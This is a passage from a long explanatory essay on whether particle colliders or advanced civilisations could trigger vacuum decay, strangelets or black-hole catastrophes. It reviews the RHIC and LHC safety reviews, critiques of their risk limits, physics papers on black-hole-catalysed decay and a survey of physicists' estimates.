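where mc² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, 0.94 GeV. This gives about 775,000 GeV. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the beams meet head-on, so all of their energy is available, but it comes to at most 14,000 GeV. The cosmic ray's collision was therefore about 55 times as energetic. Strumia notes that observatories have not settled whether such particles are protons or heavier nuclei. If this one was an iron nucleus, its 56 protons and neutrons shared the energy, and each of them hit with only about seven times the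 energy of an LHC collision.

For vacuum decay there is a much stronger comparison, because a bubble that formed far away could have reached us by now. We can therefore count every collision in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light has had time to get here. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, applied this reasoning to Brookhaven's new machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which was about to start colliding gold nuclei. They expected about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Nature has produced some 10⁴⁷ collisions of iron nuclei at similar energies, so if gold behaves like iron, the chance that RHIC would destroy the vacuum is at most about

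2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

Very heavy nuclei such as gold are about 10⁻⁵ times as common as iron in cosmic rays. Both particles in a collision have to be heavy, so natural gold collisions are rarer than iron collisions by a factor of 10¹⁰. Even then, the limit is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

### How strange matter would spread

The public worry about RHIC began with black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces it to a 1999 letter in *Scientific American*. Wilczek replied that black holes at RHIC were not credible, but that the machine might produce "strangelets", small lumps of a hypothetical stable form of matter. He thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", but the press took up the idea. Brookhaven then appointed a committee of four physicists, including Wilczek, which wrote the review.

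Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Identical quarks cannot share the same state, so packing many together forces some into high-energy states. A third kind, the strange quark, would provide more low-energy states, but strange quarks are heavier and so take more energy to make. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that the energy saved might exceed the extra energy needed to make them, in which case strange matter would be more stable than iron. Ordinary nuclei could still last almost forever, because many of their quarks would have to turn into strange quarks at the same moment.

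Whether a strangelet is dangerous depends on its electric charge. A positive one would gather electrons and sit harmlessly inside the material it landed in, like an unusually heavy atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus. This would make the strangelet positive, but it could then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus.

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how a growing strangelet might destroy the Earth. At about 0.3 billionths of a gram, the strangelet would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the planet. Above 1.5 billionths of a gram, it would be larger than an atom and could keep growing whatever its charge. It might eventually turn the whole Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius. If this happened quickly, the energy released would cause an explosion like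 a supernova.

For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to reach other matter, the stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to be able to make one. Jaffe and colleagues considered all four unlikely, especially the last two. Strangelets are cold and dense, but the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

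They also made a rough estimate. Data from earlier experiments suggest that each extra proton or neutron in a lump reduces the chance of producing it to about 0.02 of what it was, and each strange quark to about 0.2. If lumps of two particles are common, the chance of making one with 20 particles, 22 strange quarks and a charge of −1 is

0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

per collision, or 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over the planned life of RHIC.

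### Evidence from the Moon and from exploding stars

The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, and its surface contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron cosmic rays had struck this iron about 2 × 10²² times at energies equivalent to RHIC's, or about 10²⁸ times if lower-energy collisions are included. None of these collisions turned the Moon into strange matter.

However, a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up when it hit another nucleus, whereas one made at a collider might be almost at rest and so survive. Dar and colleagues therefore considered the head-on collisions that sometimes occur between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet produced there would drift until it became part of a new star. It would then consume the star, which would probably explode.

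Let p be the chance that one collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues estimated that over 10¹⁰ years, cosmic rays would have left about 10⁻⁴¹·p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of space. The gas that forms a star like the Sun fills about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so the star would contain 10¹⁶·p of them. A galaxy of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶·p stars per year. Galaxies have at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would surely have noticed if strangelets had added another half to that number. This gives

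p < 0.0025 / (2.5 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁻¹⁹

Dar and colleagues expected RHIC to produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions per year and put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

This argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted for slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second could reach the material around a collider, but in space it would decay long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this but replied that a flaw in the evidence from space doesn't make dangerous strangelets any more likely. They relied mainly on the theoretical reasons for thinking that RHIC could not make one.

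### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Black holes seemed easier to rule out. Forming one depends on how tightly energy is concentrated, which is why a batter hitting a fastball doesn't make one, even though the hit involves far more energy than a collision at RHIC. A mass M within a radius R becomes a black hole when 2GM/(Rc²) reaches 1. Jaffe and colleagues estimated this ratio at 10⁻²² for the most extreme collision imaginable at RHIC.

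That calculation assumes that gravity stays as weak at tiny distances as it is at large ones. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that later work in string theory undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that colliders of this era could not make black holes. Cuspinera, Gregory and colleagues (2018), in *Higgs Vacuum Decay from Particle Collisions?*, explain that if space has large extra dimensions, gravity could become strong at much lower energies, perhaps within reach of the LHC. They calculate that a black hole made at the LHC still could not trigger Higgs vacuum decay, though one made by cosmic rays might.

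Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly by giving off Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed this radiation, and some researchers wanted to use the LHC to test whether it existed, so critics asked how CERN could rely on it for safety. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a three-part answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, summarise it as follows:

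- Rapid evaporation follows from several different physical theories, so it doesn't depend on any one of them.
- If the black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped them. They would then have had billions of years to do harm.
- If the black holes were both stable and neutral, those from cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, but the much denser white dwarfs and neutron stars would catch them. Any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed these stars long before they reached their observed ages.

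A stable black hole that grew too slowly to destroy such stars would also take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will otherwise last. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) reached the same conclusion. It added that data from RHIC had strengthened the case against strangelets and that nothing had weakened the case against vacuum decay.

### Whether the limits were low enough

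A chance of 2 × 10⁻⁸ sounds negligible. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by the number of people who would die:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

Officials would not have allowed RHIC to run if they had known that it would kill exactly 120 people. Kent argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number, because people normally prefer to avoid gambles with very large losses. The weakest limit that Jaffe and colleagues drew from the Moon was 10⁻⁵, which allows up to 60,000 expected deaths.

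These are the highest numbers that the limits allow, and Kent accepted that the real risk might be zero. He objected that physicists had described the limits as reassuring in themselves. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But at their limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, the expected number of disasters in that time is one, so the limit is consistent with RHIC probably destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee removed the remark and recalculated the limit as one in 100,000. Kent believed that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

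Kent later guessed at how the committee went wrong. Suppose RHIC was practically certain to make a dangerous strangelet. By the first version's most cautious calculation, cosmic rays would then have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000). This tiny number makes RHIC look extraordinarily safe. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC was one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon's chance of surviving rises to e^(−1), or 37%. Its survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster but hardly any evidence against a one-in-10,000 chance.

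Kent based an acceptable limit on British rules for nuclear waste, under which the yearly risk of killing about five people could not exceed one in a million. Applying the same standard to everyone alive gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If Earth could otherwise support ten billion people at a time for the next billion years, each living a century, early extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would be about 10⁻²² per year.

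One objection is that this ignores the benefits of research, which could save many lives in ways nobody can foresee. Kent thought this partly fair, but pointed out that nobody had defended RHIC as a risk worth taking. Some people at the laboratories suggested accepting any risk smaller than that of extinction by an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replied that a natural danger is a poor excuse for adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that far more die of natural causes. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in it. That seems right even if one prefers a looser limit than his, because experimenters who set their own standard after building the machine have a reason to be lenient.

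### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

However strict the limit, someone has to show that an experiment meets it, and no argument is completely reliable. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano said in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues argue that a calculation like this gives only the probability of disaster if the reasoning behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

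P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and in that case a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake, so reducing the calculated risk further would barely change the total.

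Ord and colleagues consider one in a thousand a fairly generous estimate of how often arguments fail, since a study of medical journals suggested that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if all received close scrutiny. An argument can fail because its theory, model or arithmetic is wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps to reach their limit, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each step would give about a 0.3% chance that at least one step was wrong.

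The Brookhaven review appears to contain an arithmetic error. The mass and radius that Jaffe and colleagues used for black holes give a value of about 3 × 10⁻³³ for 2GM/(Rc²), more than ten orders of magnitude below the 10⁻²² they reported. The error was harmless because it made black holes look easier to produce than they are, but an error of that size could also have made them look harder to produce.

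Ord and colleagues then considered what it would take to call the LHC safe. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster in that case, must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a chance that low without further argument.

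This is the weakest part of their case, because a mistake in a safety argument doesn't create a danger, and disaster might still need several unlikely things to be true. If each of the four conditions for a strangelet disaster had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all four would be 10⁻⁸, far below 0.15%. But the conditions are not fully independent. Physicists use the same theory of quarks to judge all four, so one error in that theory could affect several at once.

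Ord and colleagues' advice to use several independent arguments is sounder than their numbers. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, so adding a second argument can help far more than making the first more precise. Giddings and Mangano's three-part answer is a good example of this approach. Ord and colleagues also suggest appointing a team to argue that the experiment is dangerous.

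Some critics worry that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists have described specific ways they could be dangerous.

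### Why our survival is biased evidence

Another problem with the cosmic-ray argument is that observers can exist only in places that have survived, so the Earth's survival cannot by itself show that catastrophes are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom made this point in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), published five years after RHIC began running. If catastrophes destroyed 999 of every 1,000 inhabited planets, astronomers on the remaining one would still look back on billions of years without a catastrophe.

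Tegmark and Bostrom estimate how rare such catastrophes are from the date when the Earth formed. The universe was already about nine billion years old, and many other rocky planets had formed much earlier. If the average time between catastrophes is τ, the chance that a place escapes for a time t is e^(−t/τ). With τ equal to one billion years, a place would have only a 2% chance of lasting an extra four billion years, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. Since we live on a late one, catastrophes are probably not that frequent. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9% confidence that they happen, on average, less than once per billion years.

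They then used the Brookhaven analysis to argue that accelerators add less than a thousandth of the natural risk, which limits the added risk to 10⁻¹² per year. At that limit, about 0.006 deaths would be expected per year, far fewer than Kent's 120 over ten years. The limit is still a thousand times the one Kent based on the rules for nuclear waste.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that their reasoning contains a "fundamental error", because one can't generally infer the risk to planets from when the Earth formed. The Earth's late formation is evidence about the risk only if an earlier catastrophe would have prevented it. Hostile robots spreading through space, for example, would probably take over existing planets instead of waiting for new ones to form. The formation date is also no evidence about strangelets that consume planets, since a planet that formed late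 would be in no more danger during its first few billion years than one that formed early.

The objection is sound, but it weakens the safety argument about vacuum decay much less. A bubble that passed through this region before the Earth existed would have prevented the Earth from forming, so the Earth's late formation is evidence that such bubbles are rare. For strange matter, supernovae in other galaxies are better evidence than our own survival, because we would have survived those explosions and seen them.

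Correcting for the bias also makes little difference to the limit for vacuum decay. At a rate of less than one catastrophe per billion years, we should expect at most about 14 since the Big Bang. If 10⁴⁷ natural collisions caused no more than 14, RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions have at most about a 3 × 10⁻³⁵ chance of causing one. This is about 14 times the uncorrected limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

There may also have been far more natural collisions than the safety reviews assumed. The usual estimate assumes cosmic rays are spread evenly through space, but Strumia argues that the most energetic ones probably come from small, violent sources. They would be much denser there, and the collision rate in each cubic metre is proportional to the square of the density. If these rays spent all their time in a millionth of the volume of space, collisions there would be 10¹² times as frequent in each cubic metre,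 and the total number would be a million times as large.

Strumia finds that if the sources are magnetars, which are neutron stars with extremely strong magnetic fields, the true number of these collisions could be about 10³⁸ or even 10⁵⁹ times the usual estimate. If the sources are the surroundings of giant black holes, the factor could be from 10⁶ to 10³⁵. Nobody has identified the sources, so these figures are only illustrative, but they all strengthen the case that ordinary collisions cannot start vacuum decay. The estimates cover only collisions between two particles. Strumia estimates that a collision of about a thousand such energetic particles at once has never occurred naturally, so we cannot use cosmic rays to judge whether a machine that produced one would be safe.

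## Whether advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay

An advanced civilisation trying to trigger vacuum decay would not be limited to naturally occurring collisions, since it might be able to arrange particles in ways never found in nature.

### Why 500 joules would be enough

If the Higgs field has a lower-energy state than its current one, pushing a small patch of it over the energy barrier would take very little energy. Strumia estimates the minimum at about 500 joules, roughly enough to lift a 50-kilogram person one metre. The most energetic cosmic ray on record carried about a tenth of that.

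He considers a tiny ball of radius r₀ in which the Higgs field has a strength h₀, and works out what the field does next. Usually the ball dissolves and its energy flies off as Higgs particles. It grows only if it meets two conditions. The field inside must be past the top of the ridge, which is at a strength h_top of about 10¹⁰ GeV. The ball must also be large enough for the energy released inside it to outweigh the cost of the change in field strength between its centre and its surroundings. This cost acts like the surface energy of an ordinary bubble. In natural units, the two energies are roughly

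cost ≈ 4πr₀h₀² and release ≈ 4π|λ|r₀³h₀⁴

where λ again measures how strongly the Higgs field acts on itself. The release is larger when h₀r₀√|λ| is greater than 1. The cheapest ball that meets both conditions has an energy of about 4πh_top/√|λ|. When Strumia solved the field equation on a computer, the two conditions held up well, and the more exact minimum was 500 joules.

That figure assumes that h_top is 10¹⁰ GeV, and the energy rises in proportion to h_top. If h_top instead has the value that Hiller and colleagues' calculation suggests, the minimum would be 10,000 to 25,000 joules, about the energy in a gram of sugar. Either amount would be negligible for a civilisation that could use 10³⁰ joules to launch probes to other galaxies.

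Triggering vacuum decay would be difficult because the required energy has to be in the right form and fit into a ball with a radius of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ metres, some three billion times smaller than a proton's.

### Why collisions don't work

The right form is a large number of Higgs bosons in the same place. Each boson is one quantum, the smallest possible disturbance of the Higgs field, and a quantum confined to a ball of radius r₀ has an energy of about 1/r₀. Dividing the total energy by this gives the number needed:

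N ≈ 4π/|λ| ≈ 1,000

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the ball or the height of the ridge, so a few extremely energetic Higgs bosons can't replace the thousand. Giving each boson more energy allows a smaller ball, but the number of bosons needed stays about the same. The best energy for each is around 10⁹ GeV, nearly 100,000 times that of a collision at the LHC.

To form a strong, smooth field, the quanta also have to be in phase, like the waves in laser light, which line up and reinforce each other. Physicists call this a coherent state. A thousand Higgs bosons with unrelated phases would have an average field of zero, however much energy they carried.

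To trigger vacuum decay, a collision between a few particles has to start with almost no Higgs quanta and produce a thousand coherent ones. If Higgs bosons didn't interact, the chance of producing N coherent quanta would be about e^(−N), or roughly 10⁻⁴³⁴ for a thousand. Higgs bosons do interact, so this estimate is only rough, but it explains why Strumia expects collisions to be about as ineffective as waiting for the vacuum to decay by itself.

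A violent enough collision could make vacuum decay more likely by supplying energy that an ordinary tunnelling bubble lacks. Physicists can calculate this effect for a bubble with a thin wall. The energy of the particles first has to turn into a small bubble, which then has to tunnel to the size at which it can grow. More energy makes the tunnelling easier, and above a critical energy the bubble doesn't need to tunnel at all. But turning a few particles into a smooth bubble remains very unlikely. Strumia confirms an earlier result by Voloshin that the exponent B never falls below about 16% of its usual value. In the earlier example with σ = 1 and ΔV = 0.1, a collision would improve the odds from about 10⁻⁵⁷⁹⁰⁰ to at most about 10⁻⁹³⁰⁰.

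The Higgs field probably gains even less, because its bubble would have no thin wall. Strumia cites a numerical study of a similar field in which almost all of the suppression remained up to roughly the energy of the critical bubble. In his own simplified calculation, any energy that makes tunnelling easier makes the first step harder by exactly the same amount. He had to assume a fixed shape for the ball, so this is a plausible argument rather than a proof. He also rejects "Higgsplosion", a proposal that the chance of producing many Higgs bosons at once rises sharply at very high energies.

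### Building the right wave

*Destroying the universe*, a 2026 essay on an online forum, considers several other ways to trigger vacuum decay. Squeezing matter to an enormous density would be counterproductive, because a stronger Higgs field makes particles heavier, and the extra energy this requires tends to hold the field where it is. Smashing many particles together to make a fireball wouldn't work, because heat raises the energy barrier to decay, as it did in the early universe.

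The remaining option is to build the coherent state deliberately. A bubble slightly too small to grow dissolves into a spherical wave of Higgs bosons travelling outwards. A civilisation would have to create the same wave travelling inwards, with enough precision for the bosons to converge and form a bubble.

Higgs bosons decay almost at once and have no electric charge that a machine could use to steer them, so it would have to make them on the spot from other particles. The most promising ingredients are muons (heavier relatives of the electron) and their antiparticles. *Destroying the universe* estimates that an accelerator about 25 times as long as the distance to the Moon could give muons enough energy, and finds no basic obstacle to building one. But only a tiny fraction of the muons would produce a Higgs boson when they collided with their antiparticles.

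Even those Higgs bosons would be in the wrong state. Each boson in the inward wave has to be spread over an entire spherical shell, all of it moving toward the centre, but an ordinary collision makes a boson at one spot, moving in one direction. Adding more collisions would fill the region with leftover muons and other debris, which would probably spoil the wave. To avoid this, each muon would also have to be spread over the shell, and entangled with its antimuon so that both always arrived at the same place at the right time. The machine would need about a thousand such pairs at once, and making even one looks fantastical.

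Strumia is more willing to speculate about how futuristic colliders might produce the state, either with a few beams of electrons that all spin the same way or with a double collision that sends in a wave of Higgs bosons. He also discusses how someone might control the bubble and extract energy from it.

### Whether a small black hole could start it

Bubbles in a fizzy drink tend to form on the side of the bottle, where a scratch or a speck of dirt supplies part of the surface they need. A small black hole might do the same for a bubble of true vacuum. It would also be extremely hot. A black hole of mass M gives off Hawking radiation at a temperature T given by

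kT = ħc³/(8πGM)

so it gets hotter as it evaporates and loses mass. At one kilogram, kT is about 10¹⁰ GeV, which is the strength of the Higgs field at the top of the ridge.

If the surroundings were as hot as the black hole, the chance of decay would be about e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy of the critical bubble near the black hole. This chance rises with temperature, and smaller black holes are hotter, so a small enough one would make decay fast. Philipp Burda, Ruth Gregory and Ian Moss argued in 2015 that tiny black holes could destabilise the Higgs vacuum this way. One such analysis found that black holes of up to about a billion Planck masses, or roughly 20 kg, might trigger decay before they evaporated.

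Critics object that the formula assumes surroundings as hot as the black hole, whereas a black hole evaporating in empty space has cold surroundings. Hu, Kamada and Shkerin (2026), in *False vacuum decay catalyzed by black hole in a heat bath*, explain that the two situations can give vastly different lifetimes for the vacuum. Andrey Shkerin and Sergey Sibiryakov had shown this in 2021 with a simplified model with one dimension of space. In such models, decay around a black hole in empty space can stay exponentially suppressed however hot the hole becomes. Strumia also thinks that the decay would be exponentially slow.

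Three more recent papers extend the calculation to ordinary three-dimensional space, and their results all support the critics. The first, *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (Rossi, 2025), follows a bubble outside a black hole forming from collapsing matter. It finds that a single bubble energy dominates the process, instead of the spread of energies that a heat bath would produce. The black hole makes decay slightly easier at one particular mass. For lighter holes the effect fades, and as the mass approaches zero, the exponent returns to its value in empty space.

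Geller and Telem (2026), in *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay*, start by granting much of the case for fast decay. They agree that a black hole gives off bubbles as part of its Hawking radiation, and that a small one could launch them fast enough to clear the energy barrier without tunnelling. But a bubble wall moving that fast loses most of its energy in a burst of radiation. By their equations, the energy left is at most about

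E ≈ 4πσr_s³/δ

where σ is the wall's surface energy, δ its thickness and r_s the radius of the black hole. Halving the black hole's radius doubles its temperature but cuts this energy to an eighth. Bubbles from small black holes therefore still have to tunnel through the barrier. Geller and Telem say that they have not excluded other ways for a bubble to form.

Both of those papers assume a thin wall. Gazizov, Gorbunov and Levkov (2026), in *False vacuum decay around black holes*, drop that assumption and solve the equations numerically for a simple field with a false vacuum. They write the chance of decay as e^(−F) and measure F in units of 1/g², where g is a small number that sets how strongly the field acts on itself. F is about 91 in empty space and falls to about 48 near a black hole of the size that most favours decay. It rises again to between 52 and 65 as the hole shrinks towards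 nothing.

If g is 0.1, for example, the best black hole raises the chance of decay from about 10⁻³⁹⁵⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁸⁵, but the chance is still negligible. Gazizov and colleagues explain that Hawking radiation thins out with the square of the distance from the hole, so it is hard for even a very hot hole to fill a whole bubble with energy. In the case of the Higgs field, a one-kilogram black hole is about 170 times narrower than Strumia's lowest-energy ball, so the radiation would be about 30,000 times thinner at the edge of the ball than at the hole.

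The papers' results differ for the smallest black holes, which don't change the decay rate in Rossi's calculation but still increase it considerably in the numerical one. This isn't surprising, given how different the models are. None of the three uses the actual Higgs potential, so Gazizov and colleagues are extrapolating when they conclude that black holes are probably not effective triggers with that potential either. Still, calculations using three different methods have now failed to show fast decay around a black hole in empty space, which makes the 2015 claim look unlikely.

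### Making the black hole

If the 2015 claim were right after all, a civilisation would still need a suitable black hole. Making one is in one respect easier than building a bubble, because gravity will collapse enough energy in a small enough space whatever its quantum state. The most direct method is to collide two particles at the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ GeV.

*Destroying the universe* estimates that, with existing methods of acceleration, the collider would be only somewhat shorter than the radius of the Milky Way. But Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* describes shrinking it to the size of the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the solar system. A very advanced civilisation might then be able to build one within its own planetary system. The accelerating field is limited to about 10¹⁸ volts per metre, the strength at which it turns empty space into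 pairs of particles. With a field just below that limit, a collider ten million kilometres long would be enough.

Getting two particles to collide closely enough is harder than reaching the required energy. They would have to pass within about 10⁻³⁵ metres of each other, and with beams as intense as those planned for the upgraded LHC, producing one such collision would take more than 10²³ years. A civilisation could run many colliders at once, but *Destroying the universe* concludes that it would probably need the resources of a galaxy. It is also unclear whether a collision at exactly the Planck energy would make an ordinary black hole, since quantum gravity would be strong at that energy.

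However, nobody would have to make the black hole at its final size, because one light enough to evaporate shrinks through every smaller mass. The small black holes that Crane proposed as power stations could therefore trigger vacuum decay just as well, if anyone could build them. Accidents would then be a serious worry, because any power station left to run down could set off the decay. If astronomers ever saw a small natural black hole finish evaporating, we would know that black holes don't trigger vacuum decay, but nobody has confirmed such a sighting.

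### What physicists told a survey

*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* reports a survey of physicists by Jordan Stone and colleagues. They identified 105 researchers with the right expertise and got 20 replies, 17 of them from people who had published on vacuum decay.

Respondents gave an average probability of 45.6% that our vacuum is metastable, but their answers fell into three groups. Seven people gave 10% or less, six gave exactly 50%, and seven gave between 70% and 95%. Several who chose 50% meant that nobody can know. Most respondents agreed that the theory of the known particles and forces implies a metastable vacuum, but they disagreed about whether to trust it at energies so far beyond any experiment.

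The second question was how likely it is that "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably trigger decay, on purpose or by accident, if the vacuum is metastable. The reported average is 18.8%, which doesn't fit the individual answers. Eleven people answered zero, five gave at least 90%, one gave 50% and one gave 10%. Even if the two remaining answers were zero, the average would be at least

(5 × 90 + 50 + 10)/20 = 25.5%

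Stone, Wright and Saleh's *Vacuum Decay*, the forum version of the results, does not explain the difference. It repeats the 18.8% average, the eleven zeros and the five high answers, though the high answers alone imply an average of at least 22.5%. The mistake is probably in the average, because the reported standard deviation of 42 percentage points is too large for any set of 20 answers between 0% and 100% that averages 18.8%. That standard deviation fits the listed answers well if the high ones were around 95% and the two missing ones were close to zero, which would make the average about 27%.

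Hardly any respondents held a view close to the average. More than half thought triggering decay was impossible, and a quarter thought it almost certainly possible. *Vacuum Decay* reports a higher average, 36.3%, among people who had published on the subject and rated their own judgement highly, but Stone and colleagues warn that there were too few respondents to draw conclusions.

The results may also be biased. Some physicists refused to take part because they feared headlines about dangerous colliders, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents to give low answers. One physicist complained that the survey reminded them of people who had claimed that CERN would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

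### Whether it would already have happened

Four of the eleven people who answered zero argued that if anything could trigger decay, it would have done so already. The early universe was extremely hot, and nearly 14 billion years has been enough time for every experiment we could think of to occur naturally.

The first half of this argument is weak. Heat is a poor trigger for vacuum decay, so the vacuum's survival in the hot early universe is little evidence that it would survive better methods. We also don't know how hot the early universe was. The formation of the first atomic nuclei is evidence only for temperatures up to a few thousandths of a GeV, less than a trillionth of the energy scale of the ridge.

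The second half is flawed because a violent event isn't necessarily a carefully arranged one. Exploding stars release far more energy than any laboratory, but physicists routinely cool atoms to less than a millionth of a kelvin, which probably happens nowhere in nature because even empty space is at 2.7 K. Those atoms can then move in step, much as the Higgs bosons would have to. Cosmic rays are a very thorough test of collisions between two particles, but no natural process is known to send a thousand Higgs bosons inwards in step, so our survival is almost no evidence about what would happen if someone did.

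The other reasons for answering zero were no better. Three people thought that the energy scale was too high or that quantum field theory did not allow it. The scale is far beyond current machines, but the total energy is tiny, and Strumia's calculation is done within quantum field theory. Two people objected that an experiment would act only on one place, but the bubble would spread from there by itself.

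The five who gave at least 90% argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything the laws of physics allow. They suggested accelerators as wide as the Sun, colliders that reach the Planck energy, and artificial black holes. But some things the laws of physics allow may be impossible to engineer. For example, a broken egg could reassemble itself if someone gave every molecule exactly the right velocity. Nobody can do this, and better technology might never make it possible, because the tools would also have to be made of atoms. Similarly, a civilisation that wants to shape a Higgs wave could use only the particles that affect the Higgs field, and those particles seem badly suited to the job.

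Part of the disagreement may come from the phrase "arbitrarily advanced". The survey didn't ask people how they interpreted it. If it means able to produce any state that physics permits, then the decay of a metastable vacuum can be triggered by definition, and the answer should be close to 100%. If it means the best machine that anyone could build, the answer depends on engineering that nobody has worked out. Only the second meaning bears on the future, and under it neither zero nor 100% is easy to defend.

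### A forum estimate of 25%

*Destroying the universe* estimates about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay on purpose. The table shows how it derives this estimate from a probability for each step.

| Route | Chance that the vacuum is metastable in this way | Chance that someone could exploit it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent wave in the Higgs field | 70% | 10% | 7% |
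| Small black holes acting on the Higgs field | 70% | 20% × 30% = 6% | 4% |
| Unknown vacua in quantum gravity | 80% | 20% | 16% |

In the second row, 20% is the chance that small black holes trigger decay at all, and 30% is the chance that a civilisation could make them. The essay rounds the two Higgs routes together to 10%. Treating this as independent of the third route gives

1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 24%

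The 70% estimate for the Higgs field combines a 90% chance that better measurements would confirm a metastable vacuum with an 80% chance that no unknown physics makes it stable. The 80% is more debatable, because it relies partly on the idea that new particles at energies between those of today's colliders and the Planck scale would be unnatural, since physicists would have to put their masses into a theory by hand. Physicists disagree about this kind of reasoning, and the essay acknowledges that the Higgs boson's mass is unnatural by the same standard.

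The third row matters most. It rests on the view that a theory of quantum gravity probably allows many vacua, as string theory does, and that ours is unlikely to be the lowest. The essay supposes that most theoretical physicists would put the chance of this at around 80%, but only seven of the survey's 20 respondents thought metastability of any kind was more likely than not.

The 20% chance of exploiting such a vacuum has even less support. The author offers it only "if forced to guess" and knows of no detailed study of how anyone might do it. Halving this estimate alone lowers the total from about 24% to 17%. The dispute about black holes matters much less, since the total would fall only to about 22% even if they had no effect.

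Multiplying the survey's averages gives a lower figure, around 9% with the published 18.8% and 12% with the corrected 27%. The comparison is crude because it ignores any correlation between each person's two answers. All of these numbers are too uncertain for the differences between them to mean much, but they do suggest that treating the possibility as negligible would be reckless.

According to *Destroying the universe*, an attempt to trigger vacuum decay would be very unlikely to succeed with the resources of the Earth or even the whole solar system. If the Higgs field is the only source of instability and black holes don't trigger decay, an accident is also very unlikely at any level of technology, because triggering decay would take a thousand entangled pairs of muons, which nobody would prepare by mistake. Almost all the danger would then come from deliberate attempts. Unknown physics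 might allow another trigger, and we don't know whether it would be as hard to build, so we can't count on accidents being unlikely.

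## Whether many independent settlers make a cosmic catastrophe certain

If the danger comes mainly from people who mean to cause it, the risk depends on how many people could try. A civilisation that filled its galaxy would live around billions of stars, with most settlements too far apart to monitor each other. Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that such a civilisation would almost inevitably end up destroying itself.

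### Dangers that spread by themselves

A common argument for settling space is that it provides backups. An asteroid or a nuclear war could ruin one planet, and a supernova could ruin several nearby star systems, but people elsewhere would survive. Stone agrees, but he is worried about galactic existential risks, which threaten a spacefaring civilisation of any size. Extra settlements give no protection against these, and each settlement able to cause such a catastrophe makes one more likely.

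Stone lists ten such dangers. For each, he guesses how likely it is to be physically possible and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilisation once it began.

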